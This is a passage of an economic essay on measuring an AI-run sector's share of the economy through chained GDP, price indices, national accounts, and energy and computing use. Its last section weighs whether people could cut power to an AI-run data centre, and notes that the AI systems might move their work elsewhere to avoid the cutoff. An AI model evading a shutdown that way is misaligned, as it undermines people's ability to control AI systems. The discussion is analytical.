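Subtracting chained figures causes the same kind of error. Subtracting chained computer output from chained GDP would have shown the rest of the US economy growing by 2.1% a year from 1996 to 1998, when the correct figure was 3.2%. An analyst who subtracted AI output from GDP to estimate the human-run sector's growth could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

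BEA advises against using real shares. Moulton (2003), in *Working with Chain-type Aggregates*, a presentation for the agency, wrote, "For shares, use current dollars." BEA's glossary says chained-dollar estimates are suitable for growth rates but warns against using them to calculate a component's share. In the two-sector example, following this advice means using the nominal share of 99%, which correctly shows where the money goes but doesn't show that AI output has risen a hundredfold.

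### The case of American manufacturing

American manufacturing has already been the subject of a similar dispute. *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (Houseman, 2018) reports that manufacturing's share of private-sector GDP fell from 33% in 1953 to 13% in 2016, while its share of private-sector jobs fell from 35% to just under 10%. For most of that time, its real output grew about as fast as the rest of the private sector's, but its share of GDP still fell because the prices of manufactured goods rose more slowly than other prices.

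In 2014 the economists Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth published a chart of manufacturing's share of real GDP. The line was almost flat, which suggested that factories had shed workers without becoming less important to the economy. The journalist Justin Fox sent the chart to Whelan while researching *Shares of Real GDP Don't Give the Real Story of Manufacturing* (Bloomberg View, 2018). Whelan replied that this chart and a similar one from the St. Louis Fed showed "mistaken calculations".

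Baily conceded to Fox that calling the real share constant "may be an overstatement" and that the calculation goes wrong far from the base year. But Baily stood by the basic claim that manufacturing's real output had held up much better than its share of spending, and saw no good way to fix the measure. Fox concluded that the nominal share was the better guide, but did not fully persuade Baily and Bosworth.

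Baily was right that the nominal share leaves something out. A reader who saw only the fall from 33% to 13% might think American factories were making less, when their measured output had grown severalfold. But giving the two growth rates is enough to correct that impression, without claiming that manufacturing is still the same fraction of the economy.

Even the growth rates need careful interpretation, because one industry, computers and electronic products, produced much of manufacturing's growth. Houseman found that from 1979 to 2000, manufacturing's real growth was 97% of the private-sector average with that industry included, but 45% when it was removed from both. Before 1979, removing it made little difference.

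Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon (2015), in *Measuring Manufacturing*, found that real output of computers and electronics grew by 22% a year from 1997 to 2007, although the industry never accounted for more than 13% of manufacturing's value added. Real output in the rest of manufacturing grew by 1.2% a year, a third of the published rate for the whole sector. By 2011, it was about 5% lower than in 2000.

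The 22% annual growth rate counts improvements in the machines as well as increases in the number made. When a new chip is faster than the old one and sells for the same price, statisticians record a fall in the price of computing and a rise in real output. The official price index for microprocessors fell by 52% a year from 1997 to 2011. Much of the improvement came from better designs, while a growing share of production was moving to Asia. The high growth rate was therefore a poor sign of how American factories were doing, though many commentators used it as one and inferred that automation had caused the loss of factory jobs. Houseman disputes that inference.

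An AI-run sector could produce similar figures. If one kind of AI output improved very quickly, it could dominate the sector's real growth while most of what AI-run firms made grew slowly or not at all.

### How much of the improvement do price indices catch?

Estimates of real output depend on how well statisticians separate better products from higher prices, and official price indices for the same goods can differ widely. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) compared US consumer and producer price indices. From 1997 to 2023, the consumer index for televisions fell by 15.4% a year, while the producer index for the industry that makes them fell by 1.1% a year.

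Over 26 years, those rates amount to a price fall of more than 98% on the consumer index and about 25% on the producer index. For the same spending, real television output would be at least 40 times as large under the consumer index as under the producer index. The comparison isn't perfect, since the producer index also covers audio and other video equipment, but consumer prices for those products fell quickly too, by 4.8% and 9.4% a year.

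Atalay and colleagues think the producer indices miss improvements in quality. Hedonic adjustment can capture these improvements by estimating what buyers pay for each feature of a product, such as a computer's memory, and using those estimates to compare old and new models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics applies it to 36 of the 273 basic items in its consumer index but to only three product categories in its producer index. The available data show that retailers' margins rose slightly, so falling margins do not appear to explain the gap.

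If the consumer indices are right, official figures understate manufacturing productivity growth by 0.65 percentage points a year. The shortfall is 1.38 points for durable goods and 5.51 points for computers and electronics. Compounded from 1997 to 2023, 5.51 points a year would make productivity in computers and electronics about four times as high as the official figures imply. These estimates measure productivity as output per unit of all inputs combined, so they already account for the chips and machines that manufacturers buy having improved more than the statistics show.

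The estimates are still changing. In an earlier version, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) put the shortfall at 0.8 points for all manufacturing and 1.7 for durable goods. A companion article gives the correction some support. *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators Strengthens Estimated Innovation-Productivity Relationships* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) finds that correcting the indices roughly doubles the estimated effect of innovation on productivity growth, which fits the idea that the missing quality came from research.

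Houseman warns that quality adjustment makes manufacturing look healthier than it is, while Atalay and colleagues want more of it. Both can be right, because a better screen makes a television worth more to its buyer, but counting that improvement as output doesn't measure how many televisions American factories make. The disagreement is a problem for measuring a real share, since a fast-improving sector could be many times larger under one index than under another.

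### When the order of arrival matters

Trammell describes a deeper problem that better price indices would not solve. Chain-weighting works properly only if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets in the same way however rich they are. The two-sector example assumes homothetic tastes, so its 1.98-fold rise in output doesn't depend on the route the economy took. Real people's tastes are not homothetic, because of the income effect.

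When spending patterns change with income, measured growth can depend on the order in which goods become plentiful. Suppose people spend a larger share of their money on music once food is plentiful. Growth in music then gets more weight in measured growth if it comes after the growth in food than if it comes before, even when people end up with the same amounts of both.

Trammell illustrates this with an economy that at first produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartet performances grows by 1% a year. There is a limit to the benefit people can get from either good. A simple version of Trammell's function, with F for food and S for quartets, is:

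benefit = F/(1 + F) + S/(1 + S)

Before quartets are available, real GDP grows by 5% a year. When people have 10 units of food and 1 of quartets, quartets take 75% of spending and growth has fallen to 2%. Forty-seven years later, people have 100 units of food and 1.6 of quartets, quartets take 96% of spending, and growth is 1.2%. Growth keeps falling toward 1%, even though food production is growing as fast as ever and everyone is better off for having music.

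If AI systems ran industries like farming and people ran ones like live music, the human-run sector would come to account for most spending, and its slow growth would determine the growth rate of the whole economy. Real GDP would then be a poor measure of how fast the AI-run sector was expanding.

Suppose the quartets later disappear. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that quartets stay at 1 unit while food grows, and that statisticians follow every change in very small steps.

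| Stage | Food | Quartets | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before quartets | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Quartets arrive | 10 | 1 | 987 |
| Food grows tenfold | 100 | 1 | 1,298 |
| Quartets disappear | 100 | 0 | 14 |

People end up with ten times as much food as at the start, and nothing else has changed, yet real GDP has fallen by 86%. If nobody had ever invented quartets, the same tenfold rise in food would have raised real GDP from 100 to 1,000.

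The arrival of quartets multiplies real GDP by about 10, and their disappearance divides it by about 95. Food is much more plentiful by the time they disappear, so its relative price is lower and quartets have a larger weight in real GDP. The numbers are extreme because, in this function, the first bit of music is worth 121 times as much as a little more food. A milder function would narrow the gap between the two routes but not close it.

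Trammell (2025) gives an example with full automation. At first there is only one good, and its output grows by 2% a year. People's benefit from it rises with the logarithm of its quantity, so each doubling halves the value of an extra unit. Then a breakthrough automates all production and makes a second good possible. The value of an extra unit of the new good never falls.

For 14 years, productivity in making both goods grows by 30% a year. People already have enough of the old good, so they put all the extra capacity into the new one, and by the end the old good accounts for 1/67 of spending. After that, output of the old good doubles every year and output of the new good stops growing. Each doubling of the old good halves its price, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. Real GDP therefore grows by 100%/67, or 1.5%, a year, which is slower than before automation. Without the new good,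 real GDP would grow by 100% a year, but people would be much worse off.

### Is this just the Baumol effect?

One reader of the 2025 example objected that it was simply the Baumol effect, in which a slow-growing good comes to dominate spending and lowers overall growth. On this view, automation has little to do with the slowdown. If the new good had been available all along but too expensive to buy, growth would have slowed in the same way once people had enough of the old one.

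Trammell accepted most of this, and *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) even labels the string-quartet example "Baumol cost disease". But in Trammell's example, machines can already make everything, and growth slows because they have also made something new. People who cite the Baumol effect as a reason to expect slow growth from AI usually have in mind a service that only humans can provide, and the natural reply to them is that AI will eventually provide it too.

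The reader also argued that past growth should remain a fair guide, since there is no particular reason for AI to arrive just as people's tastes shift to a slow-growing good. Trammell answered that the timing need not be a coincidence, because the advances that automate production are likely to bring new goods too. An economy growing by 30% a year would also soon be so much larger that the shift could come at almost any point during that growth.

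That shows only that growth could slow. Trammell said in 2025 that it would be surprising if new goods alone cancelled out the acceleration from automation, and noted that fast-growing new goods could add to that acceleration. In 2026, Trammell's median forecast was that real GDP growth would peak at about ten times today's rate, but the range included growth slower than today's.

Trammell also accepts that real GDP has been a good guide to prosperity in the past. Countries with higher GDP are nearly always better places to live, and later decades are nearly always better to live in than earlier ones. Those comparisons would hold even in a world where each new invention made people better off and lowered growth. So they don't establish that the one with higher real GDP of two possible futures is the more prosperous, or that a sector's output divided by real GDP would mean the same thing in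 both.

### Growth rates and directions

These objections don't apply to the growth of particular quantities. In the two-sector example, human-run output didn't change and AI output rose a hundredfold, whichever year's prices are used. The ratio of human-run to AI output also falls a hundredfold at any fixed prices, from 1:1 to 1:100 at the first year's prices and from 10,000:1 to 100:1 at the second year's. The human-run sector's real share therefore falls at any fixed prices, though its level could be almost anything, depending on the prices chosen.

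The economist Menzie Chinn recommends a similar comparison for chained data in Econbrowser's *Assessing Trends in Real Shares*, a response to Fox. Chinn takes the logarithm of a sector's real output, subtracts the logarithm of real GDP, and sets the result to zero in a starting year. A negative number means the sector has grown less than the economy since then. On this measure, manufacturing fell behind its 1960 position in 2014. The measure shows only change since the starting year, so it can't be mistaken for a share, but it still depends on real GDP and therefore on the order in which goods arrived.

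Growth can also be divided among sectors. BEA publishes each industry's contribution to real GDP growth, and unlike chained outputs, these contributions add up to the total. Whelan used this method to show that information-processing equipment accounted for 51% of the growth in real equipment investment from 1960 to 1980 and 63% from 1980 to 1998. In the two-sector example, human-run output never changes, so the AI-run sector contributes all of the growth, even at the end, when it receives 1% of spending.

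For other questions, Trammell would replace real GDP with a more specific measure, such as energy use, to indicate how fast civilisation is using up the universe's resources.

Even whether a sector's share of real output is rising or falling is certain only when one sector's products all grow faster than the other's. An actual human-run sector would contain thousands of products, some growing quickly and others shrinking, and the weights given to them could determine whether the sector's share rose or fell. From 1997 to 2007, US manufacturing grew faster than the economy with computers included and more slowly without them.

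## Why AI output is hard to count

The two-sector example gives a price and a quantity for everything, but statisticians have neither for much of what AI produces. They usually estimate output by dividing what buyers spent on a product by a price index. This method omits output that nobody pays for, and any error in the price index becomes an error in the estimated quantity.

### Work that moves inside a firm

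When a firm has AI do a job in-house, there is no sale, so statisticians see only what the job cost. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the example of a company that pays an outside provider $10,000 for a human-resources service. If the company switches to an AI provider that charges the same, the $10,000 stays in the statistics. SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990 if the company instead does the work itself with $10 of AI tokens.

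That is true only if the company passes the saving on to its customers. GDP counts final sales, and the company bought the service to make something else. If the company keeps its prices unchanged, its profit rises by $9,990 and GDP stays the same. The service still disappears from the figures, replaced by $10 of tokens and higher profit in another industry.

When households are the buyers, a drop in spending lowers GDP directly. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of a simple will dropped from $400 to $150 over 30 years, and puts the cost with AI at $0.50. Suppose a town's lawyers draft 100 simple wills a year at $150 each and ten complicated estate plans at $3,000 each, for a total of $45,000. If AI then drafts the wills at $0.50 each, total spending drops to $30,050. Measured at the old prices, the lawyers now do 67% of the town's legal work, but they receive 99.8% of the money.

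The price index could also distort the measure of the lawyers' real output, which has fallen by a third. If statisticians used the average fee per document as the price, they would see it rise from $409 to $3,000 and conclude that the lawyers' output had fallen by 91%.

Cheap AI also leads people to do things they would never have paid a person to do. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a literature review whose price falls from $2,000 to $2, so people run one before every project. A hundred of these reviews add $200 to spending but would count as $200,000 of output at the old price.

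National accountants count some things that firms make for themselves, such as software and data, as investment. They generally value these at cost, which works badly when AI makes the cost tiny. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, raises this problem for designs, advertising and films. If a design that took $200,000 of staff time now takes $500 of computing, recorded investment falls by $199,500 even though the design is the same.

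The output of public services is similarly hard to measure because statisticians often value it at the cost of the inputs. If a human-run school used AI to cut its paperwork and taught better as a result, its measured output could fall.

### AI sold to other firms

Suppose a human-run insurer sells $100 of policies to households and buys $10 of AI services to process claims. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. If neither firm buys anything else, the insurer's value added is $90 and the AI supplier's is $10. The insurer therefore accounts for 100% of final sales but 90% of value added.

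Now suppose the AI becomes 16 times better for the same $10, which is about one year's improvement by Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, and the insurer sells the same policies as before. At the first year's prices, the AI supplier's output is $160. Statisticians calculate the insurer's real value added by subtracting its purchases from its sales at those same prices, which gives $100 − $160 = −$60. Real GDP is still $100, but the insurer's share of it has gone from 90% to −60%.

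Chain-weighting in small steps gives a smaller fall in the insurer's real value added, of 27%. The insurer still appears to have become much less productive, even though it sells as much as ever, because it seems to be using far more AI to do the same work.

The result depends on whether the AI really became 16 times more useful to the insurer. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that extra speed and power may be worth little to users beyond some point, so a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output needn't mean a 2,000% rise in value. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the improvement would have added 4 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2025 if all of it had passed into final goods. They treat that as an upper bound.

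### Free products and GDP-B

Most people who use AI chatbots pay nothing. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users. At $20 a month, household spending on those subscriptions would be $3.7 billion a year. Valuing every user's access at that price would give $96 billion a year.

The higher figure isn't reliable either. Someone who declines to pay $20 has shown that the upgrade isn't worth $20 to them, but has revealed little about how much they value the free version. Korinek and McKelvey partly avoid the problem by estimating output from the computing used, which counts free use along with paid use but values a conversation by what it costs to run.

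Another approach is to ask people how much money they would accept to go without a product. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues use the answers in GDP-B, a proposed companion to GDP (the B stands for benefits). Researchers offer people different sums to give up a social network for a month, for example, and record how many accept each sum. To encourage honest answers, they carry out the offer for some participants chosen at random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting Facebook's benefits this way would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth.

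Surveys can ask how much money people would want in exchange for giving up a product. The answers measure the product's whole benefit, which spending does not, so mixing the two can distort a sector's share. Suppose a town spends $1 million a year on human-run music lessons and uses AI-run chatbots for free. The human-run share of spending is 100%. If residents would want $2 million to give up the chatbots, adding that to spending lowers the human-run share to 33%. If the same residents would want $6 million to give up the lessons, valuing both by survey raises the human-run share to 75%.

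The answers also depend on what else is available. A person might give up one chatbot for $5 because a rival is free, but want far more to give up all of them. Adding up the answers for each chatbot would therefore understate their combined value. Richer people can hold out for more money, which gives their preferences more weight. Household surveys miss the use of AI inside firms, where Coyle and Poquiz expect some of its most important effects.

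### How fast do AI prices fall?

Even when AI services have a price, statisticians have to decide how much the services have improved since last year. A matched-model index follows the price of each AI model separately. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and a rival twice as capable enters at the same price. Neither model's price has changed, so the index doesn't fall, although buyers now get twice the capability for their money.

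*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two price indexes for text and code services from January 2025 to July 2026. The matched-model index fell by 7% a year. The hedonic index, which uses benchmark scores to measure quality, fell by about 40%. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The hedonic index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

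Other estimates differ widely. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) divides the prices of leading models by a capability score and finds a fall of 38.5% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the fall at about 70% on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Korinek and McKelvey followed the cheapest model at each level of performance. The price per token fell by 97% a year, but answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price per answer fell by 94% a year.

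Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by 142% in 2025 and assume that half of that spending went to running models for users. The table shows the output growth obtained by dividing the growth in spending by each price estimate. The price estimates cover somewhat different periods, so the results are only illustrative.

| Price index | Fall per year | Implied output after one year, as a multiple of the start |
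|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 2.6 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | 38.5% | 3.9 |
| Zhu, hedonic | 40% | 4.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70% | 8.1 |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 40 |

For the same spending, a 94% annual fall in price implies ten times as much output as a 40% fall. If both rates continued for three years, the faster fall would imply a thousand times as much output.

The estimates differ partly because they include or weight models differently. Zhu's main index gives every listed model equal weight, including those that few people use. For a subset of 56 models in 2025, Zhu could weight by use, which raised the annual price fall from 86% to 95%. The higher figure is close to Korinek and McKelvey's, but it comes from a small sample on one marketplace. The choice of models matters even without adjusting for quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the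 median price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 by early 2026, or at least 74% a year. Bontadini and colleagues found a fall of only 24.5% a year for leading models over almost the same period.

The measure of capability is another source of error. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's scale showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but a price index also depends on how far apart the models are. The estimated fall in price shrank from 40% to 29%, with a margin of error that includes no fall.

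The index of Bontadini and colleagues is more fragile in this respect because it divides by the score, and the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A model that scores 150 counts as about 15% better than one that scores 130, but if 100 were subtracted from every score, it would count as 67% better.

Buyers also care more about finished tasks than tokens, and a model with a lower price per token may not be cheaper for the job if it uses more of them. Zhu couldn't establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price of a completed task, but the data covered few of the cheapest models. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate that this cost falls about thirteenfold a year.

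Official statistics are likely to be closer to the slow end. According to Zhu, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for software in its consumer price index. In the two-sector example with an elasticity of 0.5, understating the fall in prices could hide all the growth in AI output. Spending on AI falls from 50 to 0.5, while the true price falls by 99.99%. If the index recorded only a 99% fall, statisticians would conclude that AI output was still one unit. The human-run sector's real share at the first year's prices would appear to be 50%, when it is actually 1%.

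### No official category for who decides

National accounts sort businesses mainly by what they produce. In the United Nations' industry classification, manufacturing includes factories with power-driven machines as well as people who make things by hand or at home. A bakery run by an AI would be classified the same way as one run by a human baker, and no statistical office publishes figures for an AI-run sector.

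Even finding AI products in the official statistics is hard. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the detailed US tables have separate entries for three types of powered circular-saw blade but no category solely for AI. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), where the three economists work, could build a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures that combines activity from many industries. BEA has done this for the marine economy, which made up 1.8% of GDP in 2022. For AI it would need private data on sales and prices, and new official surveys would take many years.

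An AI satellite account would cover the firms that make AI, whether humans or AI run them. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of how intensively each industry uses AI, based on surveys and on usage data from AI companies. That would cover more of the economy, but it wouldn't show which firms are run by AI, because a law firm that uses many AI tools can still be run by humans.

Coyle and Poquiz compare the problem to the arrival of steam power. A table of sales between industries would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the factory system. Statisticians would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that. For AI, Coyle and Poquiz suggest surveys of tasks and of how people spend their time at work. These surveys could also record who approves prices, hires staff or overrules the software, which is closer to the information needed to measure the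 human-run sector.

### What existing accounts could recover

Bontadini and colleagues propose treating AI as a combination of software, data and computing equipment. National accounts already have categories for all three, so statisticians could use them to estimate how much income AI capital earns and how fast its rental price is falling.

AI output is hard to count because most firms rent AI through the cloud, and national accountants generally treat the fee as a purchase used up in production. Suppose a human-run retailer has $100 left after paying for its stock. It pays $80 in wages and $15 for AI services, and keeps $5 as profit. Its value added is $85, and the AI provider's is $15. Bontadini and colleagues would treat the $15 as income from AI capital that the retailer uses but doesn't own. That would raise the retailer's value added to $100 and lower the provider's by $15, leaving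 the total unchanged. If the provider were AI-run, this change alone would raise the human-run share of the pair's value added from 85% to 100%.

The higher figure is better for showing where AI is in use and the lower one for showing who receives the money, but neither identifies who makes the decisions.

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, settles some classifications. Coyle and Poquiz report that it makes AI a distinct type of software. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the revision, also makes data an asset, and firms that produce their own data value it at cost. A software licence of more than a year counts as the user's asset even if the software runs in the cloud. A server rented on a long-term contract also counts as the renting firm's asset if the firm has sole use of it and bears the operating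 risk.

Pay-as-you-go access to AI models, which Bontadini and colleagues describe as the main way firms get AI, is still treated as a current purchase. This treatment can change GDP. If an insurer with $10 million of sales to households buys a three-year AI licence for $1 million, the sales and the licence together add $11 million to that year's GDP. If it spends the $1 million on pay-as-you-go access instead, the total is $10 million. The draft chapter leaves free platform services out of the main accounts but describes an optional extended account that would include them.

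Counting AI models as investment requires an estimate of how long they keep their value. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of marketplace revenue falls by 96% in its first year, mostly because rivals release better ones. US accountants assume that software loses 33% to 55% of its value a year. Zhang and colleagues estimate that after allowing for the faster loss, $100 of spending on new model versions adds only about $14 to $25 to the capital stock. GDP would include the full $100, because it doesn't subtract the loss in value of existing assets.

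### Which way the errors push the human share

The table assumes that AI-run firms produce the AI output that statisticians miss. People currently run the leading AI companies, so much of the missing output belongs to the human-run sector. The real share is measured at prices from before AI became cheap.

| Source of error | Measured nominal human share | Measured real human share |
|---|---|---|
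| AI work without a sale | Slightly too high | Much too high |
| Free AI products | Too high | Too high |
| AI sold to human-run firms | Too high by final sales, correct by value added | Too high by final sales |
| Price index misses improvements in AI | No effect | Too high |
| Price index exaggerates improvements in AI | No effect | Too low |
| AI-run firms counted with human-run ones | Too high | Too high |
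| Unpaid human work left out | Too low | Too low |

Unsold AI work affects the two shares so differently because statisticians would value it at a different price for each. The town's 100 AI-drafted wills would add $50 to output at today's price and $15,000 at the old one. Free products could have a larger effect on the nominal share if statisticians valued them by survey, since people may want far more money to give up a chatbot than it costs to run.

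Most of these errors make the human-run sector look too large, but leaving out unpaid work makes it look too small, and today that error could be bigger than any of the others. SemiAnalysis cites an estimate from Britain's Office for National Statistics that household production, such as cooking and caring for children, is worth 63% of measured GDP. In the first year of the two-sector example, adding 63 units of unpaid work to the human-run sector's 50 would raise its share from 50% to 69%. In the second year, at the first year's prices, adding the same amount would raise its share only from 1% to 2%, because AI output is then worth 5,000. If household robots decided for themselves what to cook and clean, some of this work would move to the AI-run sector without any sale to record the change.

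## Share of energy, land and computing power

A household robot that cooks dinner makes no sale for statisticians to record, but it does use electricity. Physical quantities can therefore capture some of the AI activity that prices miss. A sector's resource share is its part of a physical total, such as energy, land or computing power. For energy:

human-run share = E(human) / [E(human) + E(AI)]

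Here E is the energy a sector uses in a year.

A kilowatt-hour in 2026 is the same amount of energy as a kilowatt-hour in 1976, so nobody has to choose a base year or estimate how much the product has improved. The sectors' energy use also adds up to the total, unlike the chained figures that put the AI-run sector at 2,525% of output.

Before Trammell suggested tracking energy use, the reader who objected to the 2025 example had argued that anyone who cares about energy use or the settling of other planets should measure those things directly, because they could grow wildly while real GDP grew slowly. Both suggestions concern totals, and dividing those totals between people and AI systems raises further problems.

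### Energy in the two-sector example

In the first year, the human-run sector uses 90 of the 100 units of energy. In the second year, it still uses 90, while AI output is a hundred times higher. The human-run share of energy use that year depends on how much energy each unit of AI output needs.

| Energy per unit of AI output | AI energy use | Total energy use | Human-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
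| Unchanged | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8% |
| Falls tenfold | 100 | 190 | 47% |
| Falls hundredfold | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Falls thousandfold | 1 | 91 | 99% |

Both sectors produce the same amount in every row. The human-run share varies from 8% to 99% only because the AI-run sector's efficiency varies. Better efficiency in the human-run sector lowers that sector's share. If people insulated their buildings and halved their energy use, their share in the tenfold case would drop from 47% to 31%, although they would produce as much as before and have lower bills.

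The elasticity of substitution doesn't appear in the formula, so the energy share can differ greatly from the others. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a tenfold gain in efficiency, the human-run sector has 99% of spending, 1% of real output at the first year's prices and 47% of energy use.

Real AI systems are becoming more efficient at about the speed the table assumes. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Even so, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If every task had become ten times as efficient, they would have done 15 times as many. But the mix of tasks was also changing, and generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple text query. We can't tell from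 electricity use alone whether the data centres ran many small tasks or fewer large ones.

These shares are also a poor measure of what people get from AI. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, calculates that the electricity data centres currently use could generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read.

Power draw can understate how much a company's computing power has grown. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period, nearly twice the growth in power draw, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

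According to the World Resources Institute, data centres' worldwide electricity use was roughly flat from 2010 to 2018, while demand for computing soared. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) reports that the energy efficiency of computing has doubled every 2.6 years since 2000. At that rate, eight years of flat electricity use would allow about eight times as much computing. Judging computing's importance by its electricity use would therefore have missed the rise of smartphones and the cloud.

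Koomey and colleagues reject the claim that efficiency always raises energy use by making computing cheaper and so encouraging new uses. They argue that energy is only one cost of computing and that adoption depends on how much benefit the new uses bring. They do accept that AI developers have so far put their efficiency gains into larger models, which has raised electricity use.

### Data centres' share of electricity

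Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. In 2025 their use rose 17%, to 485 TWh, while the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in total electricity demand at 3%. Their share therefore rose to about 1.7%.

Data centres' share of all energy is much smaller than their share of electricity, because cars, boilers and furnaces mostly burn fuel directly. The agency equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the world's final energy consumption, which implies a total of roughly 430 exajoules. Data centres' 485 TWh is about 1.7 exajoules, or 0.4% of that total.

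The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. A year earlier it had projected 945 TWh. Companies have since announced far more spending on data centres, but shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips limit how quickly they can build.

The American share is higher. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. They project 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* attributes about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025 to data centres.

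These projections are hard to reconcile. If both the American and the worldwide figures for 2030 were right, the United States would use 68% of the world's data-centre electricity, up from 46% in 2024. In 2025 the IEA itself projected only about 430 TWh for the United States. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will install. In *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), the electricity research institute EPRI raised its range for 2030 by 60%, to roughly 390–800 TWh.

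Electricity use also depends on how heavily servers are used. Smith and colleagues tested a scenario in which AI servers that answer users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle. With the same number of servers, electricity use in 2030 rose from 649 to 782 TWh.

None of these figures measures the AI-run sector's share of electricity. Data centres also stream films and store photographs, and people still direct the companies that own them. The IEA expects AI-focused centres to account for only about half of data-centre electricity by 2030. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) recommends that analysts state whether a projection covers all data centres, only publicly identified ones or only AI computing. All three would leave out the electricity that AI-run businesses use elsewhere, such as for the ovens in a bakery managed by an AI system.

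### How earlier projections fared

Forecasters have often expected computing to use more electricity than it did. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the US coal industry claimed information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Data centres used about 2% in 2020, according to an estimate that Koomey and colleagues cite. Information technology also includes devices outside data centres, but they use far too little electricity to make up the difference. Koomey, in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, calls overestimation a common tendency that researchers have documented for decades.

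Koomey and colleagues also compared forecasts by a large sample of US utilities with what happened from 2009 to 2023, and found that they were typically too high. Nvidia, a chipmaker with an interest in calming fears about AI's power use, paid for their report, but the forecasts and generation figures come from the utilities' own filings with the federal regulator.

Some forecasts were too low. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report predicted flat demand, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, but its 2024 report found that data centres' load had tripled in a decade. The new estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the 2024 report's range, partly because the industry has since lowered its count of AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024.

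One reason for the overestimates is that developers ask several utilities for a connection and then build in only one place. The World Resources Institute describes this as "phantom" demand, which planners may count more than once. A forecast of the AI-run sector's energy share that relied on such requests would also be too high.

### Using a resource, owning it and cutting it off

Electricity figures show who uses a resource. Someone else may own it, and a third party may be able to cut it off.

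Suppose a town's human-run utility supplies an AI-run data centre that draws 100 megawatts, while everyone else in town draws 10. The data centre uses 91% of the electricity. A pension fund owns the building and the chips. The utility uses hardly any of the power itself, but its engineers can open a switch and disconnect the data centre.

Batteries would then take over at once, followed by backup generators, since data centres normally have both. If the generators had fuel for two days, the utility would have to hold out for longer than that, and someone would have to stop the fuel deliveries. In the meantime, the AI systems might move their work to another data centre, or a court might order the utility to reconnect. The utility would also lose 91% of its sales. Being able to cut the power gives people leverage only if the disconnection would harm the data centre more than it would harm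 them, and if they could hold out long enough.

Some data centres accept non-firm grid connections, which let the grid operator reduce their supply when power is short and may get them connected sooner. The IEA recommends that operators explore such connections. The grid operator can reduce supply only for reasons set out in the contract, such as a heatwave, so its power is much narrower than a general right to switch off AI systems.

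A data centre with its own power plant may not need the utility. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites the research firm Cleanview's finding that a third of planned US data centres are "behind the meter", with generators on their own side of the connection. Most of these would burn gas, so a pipeline operator, rather than the utility, might be able to cut them off.

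Many of these plants may never be built. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects with onsite gas power. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas capacity to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Smith and colleagues' main projection implies that US data centres will need 148 GW of connection capacity by then, so most would probably still depend on the grid.

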